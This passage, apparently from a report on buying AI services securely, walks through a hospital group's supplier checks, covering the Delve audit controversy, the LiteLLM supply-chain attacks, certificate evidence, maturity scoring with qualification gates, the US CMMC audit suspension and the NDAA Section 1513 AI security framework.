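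According to TechInformed, Delve replied on 20 March that it does not conduct audits, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve later called the episode a malicious attack and accused DeepDelver of fabricating claims and cherry-picking screenshots. Y Combinator, a start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because of a breakdown of trust, according to Hills's *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. That decision was not a finding of fraud, and Delve still disputed the allegations.

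The AICPA has since told its *peer reviewers*, accountants who inspect other firms' work, what to look for. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an auditor breaks professional standards if it ignores each client's particular risks and so produces identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Reviewers who see warning signs should compare several audits, often about five. The article does not name Delve, but the leaked reports would fit this description if auditors signed them unchanged. The hospital group can make a similar comparison when two of its suppliers use the same auditor. Similar wording in the controls is normal, but identical findings are a good reason to call and ask about them.

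LiteLLM, a Delve customer, advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification on its website, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the work. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would recertify for both with the help of Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's undated notice *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced the new report. It mentions the plan to recertify for ISO 27001 but no new certificate.

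### Would sound certificates have stopped the attacks?

DeepDelver's accusations and the malware in LiteLLM became public within a week of each other, but that timing doesn't show that bad certificates let the attackers in. DeepDelver's findings are a good reason to distrust reports arranged through Delve, though they don't prove that LiteLLM's reports were false. LiteLLM may have started its certification again because it doubted those reports or to reassure its customers.

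Even a careful audit would have had only a modest chance of preventing the March attack. The attackers got in through a poisoned security scanner and stole permanent publishing credentials. An auditor might have noticed those credentials if LiteLLM had listed replacing them regularly as one of its controls. SOC 2 also has a criterion for managing vendors, but an auditor would probably have concentrated on companies that LiteLLM paid, and the scanner was free. Many auditors would have counted the use of a scanner in LiteLLM's favour. Even if an auditor had found a problem, that would have helped only if LiteLLM had then fixed it.

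An audit would have been even less likely to prevent the October attack. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for releases that same week, so no report available to customers beforehand would have covered the change. The leaked key gave access to an experimental tool, which an auditor might have left out of scope.

The hospital group might not have seen the reports anyway, because LiteLLM offered them on request to enterprise customers and the group uses the free version.

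### Outside scans and ratings

Rating companies scan the machines that a business exposes to the internet and sell the results, often as a score, to that business's customers. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the rating company Black Kite found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2 per cent of 18,160 AI companies. Black Kite sells such ratings, so it benefits when buyers worry about their suppliers.

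A "critical" flaw could do great damage, but attackers may have no practical way to use it. Black Kite (2026) reported in May that only 58 of the more than 48,000 flaws published in 2025, about one in 800, were a genuine threat to companies' supply chains that attackers could find and exploit.

AI companies may also be no slower to fix flaws than anyone else. Tenable's *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations* (2026) cites a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, in which the median time to fix a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Suppose critical flaws affect a company four times a year, at random, and it takes 43 days to fix each one. The chance that it has at least one open on any given day is:

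1 − e^(−4 × 43/365) ≈ 0.38

If every company patched at that ordinary speed, a scan could still find a critical flaw at more than a third of them. The figure of four flaws a year is an assumption, and the result shows only that 34.2 per cent isn't necessarily a sign of unusual neglect.

For a single supplier, a bad scan result is a reason to ask which flaw the scanner found, how long it has been open and whether anybody has confirmed it. Scanners often guess a program's version from its responses, and they can attribute a machine to the wrong company. A clean result reveals little about risks inside the company, such as LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule.

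Even a rating that predicted breaches well would leave a lot of doubt about any one supplier. If 2 per cent of well-rated suppliers had a breach in a year, and poorly rated ones had three times the risk, or 6 per cent, then 94 per cent of the poorly rated suppliers would still have no breach.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has two levels. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the assessment. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. The government's evidence for the scheme comes largely from insurance claims. DSIT cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy.

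The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, put the figure at 92 per cent in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech in October 2024. She said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. The government's overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives the same figure, but for organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". That group differs from certificate holders because some organisations use the controls without a certificate.

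These figures can't prove that certification prevents attacks, because organisations mostly choose whether to certify. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024. Such a small group could easily be more careful than the rest. In DSIT's survey, holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never certified, and 76 per cent of holders had taken precautions beyond the scheme's controls. They also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate.

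Suppose that careful organisations have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year, careless ones have a 10 per cent chance, and the certificate makes no difference to either. If 95 per cent of holders are careful but only 20 per cent of the others are, the claim rates are:

Holders: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Others: 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%

Holders would make 82 per cent fewer claims even though the certificate did nothing. Comparing organisations with the same policy doesn't remove this problem and may add another. The insurance comes free with certification, so some holders may forget they have it, while an organisation that paid for the same cover probably remembers to claim.

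The controls themselves probably help. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which they dealt with 99 per cent of the flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet, while none were dealt with without them. The real benefit of certification is therefore likely to be above zero but below 80 per cent. A better study could use the 35 per cent of holders who first certified mainly because of a government contract. They had less choice about certifying, so researchers could compare their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that had no such contract.

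The evidence that the certificate reduces incidents through suppliers is weaker. Clark said that organisations that require it from their suppliers have fewer such incidents. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8 per cent of users had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57 per cent found it too difficult to judge whether there had been one.

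### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks favourable evidence from strongest to weakest, assuming the buyer has seen the full document.

| Rank | Evidence | What a good result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An inspection of something the buyer picked | One control worked on one day |
| 2 | A penetration test with a retest | Skilled people failed to get in by the routes they tried, or the repairs worked |
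| 3 | A recent SOC 2 Type 2 report on the right service | The listed controls mostly worked over the period |
| 4 | STAR for AI Level 2 under the 2026 rules | An auditor checked the AI security controls |
| 5 | An ISO 27001 certificate with its statement of applicability | The supplier manages security in an organised way |
| 6 | An ISO 42001 certificate alone | The supplier manages AI in an organised way |
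| 7 | An outside scan | The supplier's public machines had no obvious flaws that day |
| 8 | A questionnaire or STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier was willing to put its answers in writing |

The order is partly a matter of judgement. The inspection comes first because the supplier has the least control over it, but the SOC 2 report covers far more, so a buyer who could have only one might reasonably prefer the report. Unfavourable evidence needs a different order, because no certificate outweighs a scan that finds a database of patient records open to the internet.

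The hospital group should ask its database vendor for a SOC 2 report, a penetration test and an inspection, because the vendor can read every patient record. It will probably have to accept a report and a test summary from the model host, which has less reason to let one customer inspect it. The labelling firm may be too small to afford an audit, so the group could send it a questionnaire, ask for proof of ten answers, and spend an hour logged in as a labeller. This would cost little, and the group would learn more from it than from a certificate for the firm's head office.

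## Turning security maturity into a buying criterion

Even with good evidence about each supplier, the hospital group needs a way to grade their security and a rule for weighing those grades against price. For example, one supplier may build its software carefully but protect its accounts badly, while another does both fairly well but charges more.

### What a maturity level measures

A *maturity level* grades how completely and reliably an organisation carries out a practice, while a list of controls records whether a safeguard exists. A supplier that usually revokes leaked keys could be listed as having that control. A maturity assessor would also ask who is responsible, whether the steps are written down, and how the supplier confirms that an old key has stopped working. These questions can expose lapses like LiteLLM's unrevoked master key.

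The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022) contains 356 practices in ten domains, such as access management and third-party risk. Energy companies were its first users, but any organisation can apply it. Each domain gets its own maturity indicator level (MIL).

| Level | What the organisation does | Example: listing its equipment |
|---|---|---|
| MIL0 | Does not perform the initial practices | Has no list |
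| MIL1 | Performs them, perhaps without a plan | Lists the equipment that important services need |
| MIL2 | Does more, documents it, and provides enough people and money | Adds equipment an attacker could exploit, and details such as firmware versions |
| MIL3 | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, ensures that staff have the skills, and tracks results | Lists everything and updates the list when systems change |

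To reach a level in a domain, an organisation has to perform every practice at that level and below, so one missing MIL1 practice keeps the domain at MIL0. But the self-evaluation tools count a "largely implemented" practice as performed, so a supplier at MIL3 may still have gaps.

Higher maturity levels should make a vendor more likely to keep a practice under pressure, unlike LiteLLM, which relaxed its approval rule for releases so it could work faster. But a low level doesn't prove the work is bad. The US Department of Energy acknowledges that experienced people can get good results without a formal process, although others may struggle to repeat them. It also advises against automatically aiming for MIL3 everywhere, because the benefit may not justify the cost.

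The model is mainly meant to help organisations improve themselves. According to the US Department of Energy's overview, *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)*, the department never collects results from the self-evaluations it helps with. A buyer that asks a supplier for its maturity levels will therefore usually get the supplier's own figures.

### RAND's scale of attackers

A maturity level doesn't show which attackers a supplier could keep out. A supplier might reliably follow practices that stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence agency. RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand, and lists measures for reaching them. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

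| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Measures it adds for suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Review vendors' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Keep a software inventory, and expect suppliers to match the organisation's own security |
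| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Use only software built to SLSA level 3 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

The scale is less useful to a hospital than it looks, because it covers only the theft of model weights. A model host could protect its weights to SL4 and still suffer outages or leak patients' notes through a support tool. RAND also says its lists of measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. If a host advertises "SL3", the buyer should ask which measures it has in place and who checked them.

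RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to research know-how, which is harder to contain because someone can pass it on in a short conversation.

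The hospital group can still use RAND's descriptions of attackers to decide what its suppliers need to withstand. Criminals and dishonest employees are its most likely attackers, which points to roughly SL3. It can then use maturity levels to grade how reliably each supplier carries out the necessary practices.

### Setting the requirements for a gateway

Suppose the group decides to replace its free copy of LiteLLM with a gateway from a company that will sign a contract. It could run the purchase in six steps:

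1. Rank the purchase by criticality. The gateway came third among the group's suppliers, so it needs minimum security levels. A tool that never handles patient data might need only a few cheap checks.
2. Choose the practices that matter most for this product.
3. Set a minimum level for each practice.
4. Name the proof that the group will accept.
5. Score the bidders.
6. Compare the prices of those that meet every minimum.

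The group should finish the first four steps before it invites bids, so that companies can decide whether to take part and nobody can adjust the rules to suit a favourite. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* (2025) likewise tells suppliers the required level at the earliest contact with the market. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Choosing secure and verifiable technologies* (2024) recommends starting with low-cost checks, so the group should look for obvious failures before it pays anyone to examine a bid in depth.

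The two LiteLLM attacks suggest four practices: protecting the integrity of builds, controlling the accounts that can change release rules, withdrawing bad releases quickly, and controlling outside tools and other sub-suppliers.

The group grades each practice from 0 to 5. The SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a self-assessment from a security training company, uses a similar scale. In its question about AI suppliers, level 2 means occasional manual checks, level 3 a documented process and level 4 automatic scanning before purchase and deployment. The group sets level 3 as the minimum for all four practices and writes its own descriptions:

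| Practice and weight | Level 1 | Level 3 (minimum) | Proof of level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build integrity, 0.3 | Engineers can publish from their laptops | Every release comes from an isolated build, with a signed record of its source | The bidder traces a release that the hospital picks |
| Access control, 0.3 | One account can switch off the release rules and publish | Each action needs two people with physical login devices | One engineer tries each action alone while the hospital watches |
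| Incident response, 0.2 | Whoever is awake improvises | Staff on call can withdraw a release at any hour, and practise doing so | Timed records of the latest practice |
| Control of sub-suppliers, 0.2 | Nobody lists the outside tools in the build pipeline | The bidder lists, pins and reviews them | The list, compared with the files that control one build |

*Supplier Security Requirements*, from Ireland's Innovation Value Institute, grades buyers on how they handle supplier security. A buyer at level 2 uses standard clauses and may audit suppliers only after an incident. At level 3 it has standard requirements for most purchases and plans its audits, and at level 4 the audits include indirect vendors. A group new to this should probably start with a few demanding purchases, like the gateway, before trying to score every supplier.

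### Two bids for the gateway

Two companies bid, and the hospital's assessors give them these levels:

| Practice | Weight | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build integrity | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Access control | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Incident response | 0.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Control of sub-suppliers | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

The weighted score S multiplies each maturity level, m, by its weight, w, and adds up the results:

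S = Σ w·m

A: 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8

B: 0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.5

Bidder A has the higher score, although one stolen account could put malware into every customer's gateway. The minimum of 3 on every practice excludes A and leaves B. This kind of minimum is a *qualification gate*, which a bidder has to pass before the buyer compares anything else.

A's three top marks contribute 3.5 points, as much as B's whole score, so A would tie with B even if it had no access control at all. A weighted average lets strength in one practice make up for weakness in another, but in real security it often can't. An excellent build process is little help if an intruder can switch off its rules. RAND similarly warns that extra spending against one type of attack doesn't compensate for a gap in the defences against another. The average also treats the step from level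 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, without good reason.

The SANS Institute uses a gentler rule than a gate. It groups its questions into three areas, and the overall result is capped at one level above the weakest area. If the hospital applied this rule to its four practices, A's score would drop from 3.8 to 2, while B would keep its 3.5. This would suit a buyer who wants to penalise a serious weakness without automatically excluding the bidder.

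### When bidders score themselves

Suppose the hospital lets the bidders grade themselves, and A falsely claims level 3 for access control. A then passes the gate that would otherwise exclude it, and its score rises to 4.4, which makes it the clear winner. A gate can therefore make lying more tempting, because a single level may decide who wins the contract.

The SANS Institute tells users to rate themselves no higher than level 2 on anything they can't support with a document, policy or measurement. Under this rule, A's claim would count as 2 at most, and A would fail. An honest bidder could also fail. If B had no documents showing how it controls its sub-suppliers, its 4 for that practice would become 2. The hospital should therefore give bidders a deadline to supply missing evidence before it excludes anyone.

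Self-scores can be wrong by much more than two levels. The US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* describes a company that had to implement the security controls in NIST SP 800-171. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the company had implemented only 22 per cent of the controls. It corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. Until then, it would have met any minimum score of 104 or below.

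The settlement resolved a lawsuit by a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the money. A hospital group can't count on an insider coming forward, so it should check the scores that decide the result. Here it should check access control first, because that is the only practice on which A falls short.

### Gates, scores, lists and expected loss

A buyer can also use a list of approved suppliers, or add the likely cost of a security failure to each supplier's price, though these methods can fail in different ways.

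| Method | Most useful for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Weaknesses that no other strength can offset | Assessors make mistakes, or the minimum is for the wrong practice |
| Weighted score | Choosing among acceptable bidders | A strong average hides a dangerous weakness |
| List of qualified bidders | Repeated purchases of similar products | Entries go out of date, or buyers use the list for another purpose |
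| Expected loss added to price | Deciding whether better security is worth paying for | Nobody knows the probabilities, or a rare loss would be ruinous |

Each gate adds a chance of excluding a good supplier by mistake. Suppose a bidder meets every minimum, but assessors have a 5 per cent chance of marking it too low on each practice. With four gates, the chance of wrongly excluding it is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent. With 20, it is about 64 per cent. The hospital should keep gates for the few practices that could cause serious harm, and have a second assessor look at any failure.

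Grouping many requirements behind one gate reduces this problem but brings back averaging. Under HITRUST's *Certification Thresholds*, a company needs at least 62 in every domain to earn the r2 certificate, which is common in US healthcare, but each domain score is an average of the requirements within it. Schellman, which carries out the assessments, gives the weights for each requirement: 15 per cent for having a policy, 20 for a procedure, 40 for putting it into practice, 10 for measuring the results and 15 for managing them. A company that fully earns the policy, procedure and practice marks scores 75. If it does this for nine of the ten requirements in a domain and ignores the tenth, it averages 67.5 and clears the threshold, though it may have to agree to a plan to fix the gap.

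Buyers can assess suppliers before any particular purchase by keeping a *list of qualified bidders*. CISA's *Mitigating ICT Supply Chain Risks with Qualified Bidder and Manufacturer Lists* (2021) describes the benefits. Buyers don't have to repeat the same checks, and suppliers know the requirements in advance. When a supplier improves its standard product to get onto a list, its other customers benefit too. But the list's owner needs staff to add new companies, update the criteria and reassess suppliers after events such as mergers. CISA also warns that a list can give buyers a false sense of security if they assume it covers more risks than it does. A hospital group buying a single gateway has little reason to build a list, but a network of hospitals might share one.

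Gates and lists don't show how much to pay for security above the minimum. Suppose a third gateway company, C, scores 3 on every practice and charges $40,000 a year, while B charges $52,000. Both pass. The hospital could add the expected loss to each price:

adjusted price = price + probability of a breach × cost of a breach

If a breach would cost $500,000, and its yearly chance is 2 per cent with B and 4 per cent with C, then:

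B: $52,000 + 0.02 × $500,000 = $62,000

C: $40,000 + 0.04 × $500,000 = $60,000

C is slightly cheaper. If a breach would cost $700,000, B is cheaper, at $66,000 compared with $68,000 for C. The result depends on invented probabilities, and no maturity scale described here gives a breach rate for each level. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows what the hospital would have to believe to choose B. With these probabilities, it would have to believe that a breach would cost more than $600,000.

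That estimate should include more than the repair bill. The Australian Signals Directorate also lists lost productivity, damage to reputation, stolen information and extortion. Harm to patients matters even if the hospital never pays for it. Very different risks can also have the same expected loss. A 2 per cent annual chance of losing $500,000 and a 0.02 per cent annual chance of losing $50 million both come to $10,000 a year, but the larger loss might close a hospital.

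### Paperwork, small firms and open source

Maturity levels partly reward paperwork, as critics argue, since the Department of Energy's model requires documented procedures from MIL2 upwards. Documents have some value because they help a practice continue after the person who devised it leaves. HITRUST's weights show one way to limit the problem. A company with perfect policies and procedures that it never follows gets 35 out of 100 for a requirement, well below the 62 needed to pass. But a small team that does everything properly and writes nothing down gets only 40, so it fails too. The hospital can avoid much of this by accepting demonstrations, such as an engineer trying and failing to publish a release alone, which is stronger evidence than a written policy.

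Assessments also take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If preparing for one costs $60,000, a company with $1 million in revenue spends 6 per cent of it, while a company with $100 million spends 0.06 per cent. *Graded requirements* reduce this burden because they are lighter for suppliers whose failure would do less harm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model Question Sets* lists questionnaires of 7 pages for Level 0, 56 for Level 1, 73 for Level 2 and 72 for Level 3. Page counts are a rough measure of work, but they suggest that a small firm would find the step from Level 0 to Level 1 the hardest. A buyer that wanted to help small firms should add a level between those two.

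The buyer can also do part of the assessment itself. OWASP SAMM, a maturity model for software development, suggests talking to people in different roles at the supplier or running a small maturity evaluation. If the supplier's security is weak, the buyer should discuss the supplier's plans to improve it and decide whether they are enough.

A time-limited improvement plan turns such a promise into an obligation. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Improvement Plan (CIP)*, a supplier without the required level of certification must submit such a plan. Under the scheme's previous version, the plan was contractually binding. The ministry's *Cyber Implementation Plan* (2024) explains that a bidder without a Cyber Essentials certificate could promise to have one by the start of the contract and propose other protections until then.

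The hospital could offer A the same chance. A might need two months to change its access rules. HITRUST requires a new control to operate for at least 90 days before an assessor tests it, so under a similar rule the plan would take about five months. During that time, A's gateway should handle only invented notes, and the contract should end if A misses the deadline. But B is ready to start, so the hospital has little reason to wait. A plan would make more sense if no bidder passed, or if a good bidder had a smaller gap that the hospital could cover for a few months. The hospital should also offer the same terms to every bidder. Otherwise B, which paid for good access control before it bid, could lose to a company that has only promised it.

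Open-source projects fit poorly into this process because nobody is bidding. OWASP SAMM's *Security Requirements* covers contracted suppliers, while third-party libraries fall under a different part of the model. A hospital that sent questionnaires to volunteers would probably get no reply. If it then banned their software, it might buy a commercial product that contains the same libraries. The hospital should judge free software on public evidence and on the protections the hospital itself has in place, such as pinned versions and a delay before updates. A company that sells support for an open-source gateway can still bid, and the hospital can grade how that company checks and releases the code.

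### Too few bidders, and gaming the rules

If only A and B had bid, the gate would have left B without a competitor. B might then raise its price, so the hospital should collect binding prices before it announces who has passed. The hospital could also call its model host directly, without a gateway, which limits how much B's gateway is worth.

The group can check early whether its minimum is realistic by asking likely bidders which levels they could prove today. If only one could prove level 3 in all four practices, the group could allow more time or drop the least important gate. It should keep the gate for access control even if that leaves one bidder, since more competition won't make A's product safe. CISA argues that clear criteria can attract more bidders and lower prices. This is plausible where suppliers expect many customers to want the same thing, but one hospital's gateway requirements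 are unlikely to have that effect.

Bidders can also improve their scores without becoming much safer. They may fix problems just before an assessment, or show the hospital their best product and then sell it a different one. HITRUST's 90-day rule makes last-minute fixes less useful, and HITRUST also requires new policies and procedures to have been in place for 60 days. The hospital can limit other ways of inflating scores by assessing the exact product it will buy and choosing which release to trace only after the bids arrive.

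A weighted score alone would give A little reason to fix its access control, because A already scores higher than B. The gate prevents A from winning until it fixes the problem.

The buyer can cheat too, by looking at the bids and then setting the weights so that its preferred vendor wins. If the hospital changed the weight for access control and kept the others in proportion, A would score higher at any weight below about 0.39, and B at any weight above it. The group should record the weights and the reasons for them before it opens any bid, and have somebody outside the purchasing team keep a copy.

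## Government rules that make security a condition of sale

One hospital group can reject a gateway company with weak access control, but it can't make a whole industry improve. Governments have more influence because they buy far more and can pass laws. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys from about 200,000 companies. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a qualification gate for those companies, so it is a good test of whether making security a condition of sale works on a large scale. The department suspended CMMC's outside audits in July 2026, four months before many contractors would have needed one to win work.

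### How CMMC works

CMMC mostly checks that contractors follow rules that already bind them. The US government's audit office, GAO, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that contractors have had to meet specified security requirements since 2016, but that the Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that they did so inconsistently.

The required level depends on the information a contract involves. *Federal contract information* is non-public information that the government provides, or a company produces for it, under a contract. *Controlled unclassified information* (CUI) is more sensitive information that is not classified, such as technical data about a weapon.

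| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 | The company itself or, for defence-related CUI, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

A higher level in this programme means more requirements and a stricter assessor. Despite the programme's name, these are not maturity levels like those in the Department of Energy's model, because they don't grade how reliably a company carries out each practice.

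The manager of a defence programme chooses the level for each contract, and the contracting officer states it in the invitation to bid. A bidder must hold that level when the department awards the contract. Subcontractors that receive the information need a level too. At Level 2 a company can win a contract with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days, but Level 1 allows no gaps.

The outside assessors are private firms, and each must pass a Level 2 assessment by the government. The Cyber AB, a private body under contract to the department, authorises them.

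The department planned to introduce all this in phases. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside assessments at Level 2, and Level 3 would have followed a year later.

### Why the department suspended the audits

On 13 July 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, froze Phase 2 and every later step. The memo she signed called CMMC a "compliance checklist" that was driving small businesses and new entrants away from defence work, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the decision was made because the later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, and because more than 100,000 companies needed an assessment from only about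 100 assessors.

Outside audits account for the smaller part of a small contractor's compliance costs. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) compares two estimates from the Small Business Administration, the government agency that supports small firms. A small contractor that needs an outside assessment would spend about $593,800 on compliance, while one that can assess itself would spend about $388,600. The suspension therefore saves about $205,200, or 35 per cent. The rest pays for security measures that contractors still have to take.

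In practice, the suspension may save some firms much more than that. A firm that never carried out the required measures has so far avoided the $388,600 that an audit would have forced it to spend. Such firms save money by going without the security that the programme was meant to provide.

The shortage of assessors is harder to judge. The figure of about 100 refers to firms, and according to GAO there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified individual assessors in December 2025. McLaughlin and Rishikof calculate that, at half capacity, these firms could have issued about 2,939 Level 2 certificates between November 2025 and June 2026. They issued 1,666, so the assessors apparently had time to spare. The department had expected only about 500 companies to certify in the first year, so the programme was ahead of its forecast.

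But that spare time would not have been nearly enough for 100,000 companies. A certificate lasts three years, so keeping them all certified would take this many assessments a month:

100,000 ÷ 36 ≈ 2,800

McLaughlin and Rishikof put monthly capacity at just over 400 on a cautious assumption, which implies a maximum of about 800. Even that maximum is less than a third of what the department would eventually need. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the department needed thousands of assessors.

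But the department did not need all those assessments by 10 November. A company would have needed a certificate only to win a contract that required one, and more assessors might have entered the market once demand was certain. The main danger was a rush in the autumn. Companies obtained only 279 new Level 2 certificates in June, the busiest month in McLaughlin and Rishikof's data, and iTnews' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reported that some suppliers were already complaining of long waits. The capacity estimate may therefore include assessors who were unavailable where or when companies needed them.

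GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Starting more gradually, with the contracts involving the most sensitive information, would probably have worked better than a complete halt. A private buyer that wants to demand certificates should find out how many assessors there are before setting a deadline.

### What contractors still have to do

Contractors must still protect the government's information, post their self-assessment scores in a government database and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Each year, a senior official at each company must affirm that the company complies. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) adds that a contract that already requires an outside assessment stays binding until the contracting officer changes it. According to Byte Back (2026), the department has told its officers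 to remove these terms, including Level 3 requirements, from invitations to bid and existing contracts.

Lawyers disagree about whether the department can still ask for an outside assessment in a new contract. Fuentes and colleagues think it can, at its discretion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) says contracting officers may require only self-assessments for now. The second reading matches the Department of War's official programme page, which limits the programme to self-assessments, alongside "select government-led assessments" of compliance with NIST SP 800-171. A bidder should rely on the wording of the particular invitation.

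The suspension may increase a contractor's legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that makes a false claim knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. An outside assessment would have given an honest company evidence in its defence, but now the executive who signs the yearly affirmation has to rely on the company's own records. MORSECORP is not the only company to have reported an inflated score. According to Burr & Forman's *Another CMMC Pause*, government assessors gave another company a score of −170 three years after it had certified a much higher one.

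The 110 requirements could also spread beyond defence. In June 2026 the council that writes US purchasing rules updated a proposal to apply similar requirements to CUI under all federal contracts. A supplier that left defence work to avoid the requirements might then face similar ones at another agency.

### The fight over reform

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and asked the industry for its views. Davies said the department received more than 1,100 responses, and that over half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Respondents chose to take part, and many had a financial interest in the answer, so this is not a reliable survey of contractors. Universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC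 Program Review*).

Davies's main criticism is that an assessment shows a company's security on one day, while threats change constantly. She also points out that CMMC protects data but not the machinery in factories, although the department depends on what those factories make. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment, which also shows security on only one day and is easier to falsify.

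Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, defends the programme in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) and argues that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB supports cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the rules, but wants to keep outside verification. It has an obvious interest in doing so, since its role depends on the audits. McLaughlin and Rishikof note that the two July memos discuss burdens and red tape at length without mentioning China, Russia or espionage, the threats that led to CMMC.

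They also doubt that the suspension is legal. CMMC rests on two regulations that the department adopted after public consultation, and a memo cannot normally repeal a regulation. The department's best defence is that the regulations let it decide how fast to introduce each phase. That might justify a delay, but it is a weaker justification for removing requirements from existing contracts or for banning all waivers, which the regulations allow officials to grant case by case.

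DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* that an assessment firm in Florida has sued over the pause, arguing that the department bypassed public rulemaking. Even if the firm wins, the court might restore the requirement only for the parties to the case.

By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the December lawsuit shows that the audits were still on hold. Davies and her colleague Michael Duffey, who runs purchasing, have not ruled out scrapping the programme. The Department of War's *Brilliant at the Basics* lists ten basic security practices for small suppliers.

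CMMC shows that a big buyer can get companies to seek certificates, since 1,666 did so before most of them had to. It has not shown that certified contractors suffer fewer thefts, because both sides use figures on certificates, costs and assessors, not breaches.

### Section 1513 and security rules for AI

CMMC covers AI suppliers that handle the department's information, but its requirements were written to keep information confidential. They don't require checks for poisoned training data or backdoors planted in a model's weights. Congress addressed this gap in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025.

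U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. It covers the finished system and the parts behind it: source code, model weights, training data, the methods used to develop the system and the software used to test it. The framework must deal with:

- counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain
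- tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of models and data
- risks from insiders, and staff training
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The strictest requirements will apply to the most capable AI systems, which attackers most want to steal. Contractors will have to give these systems protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. This resembles RAND's approach of matching protection to the attacker, although the act doesn't use RAND's levels.

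The secretary must then change the department's purchasing rules so that the framework binds any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI under a defence contract. The requirements should fit each company's task, so the firm that trained a model and a firm that only hosts it might face different ones. The secretary must also weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

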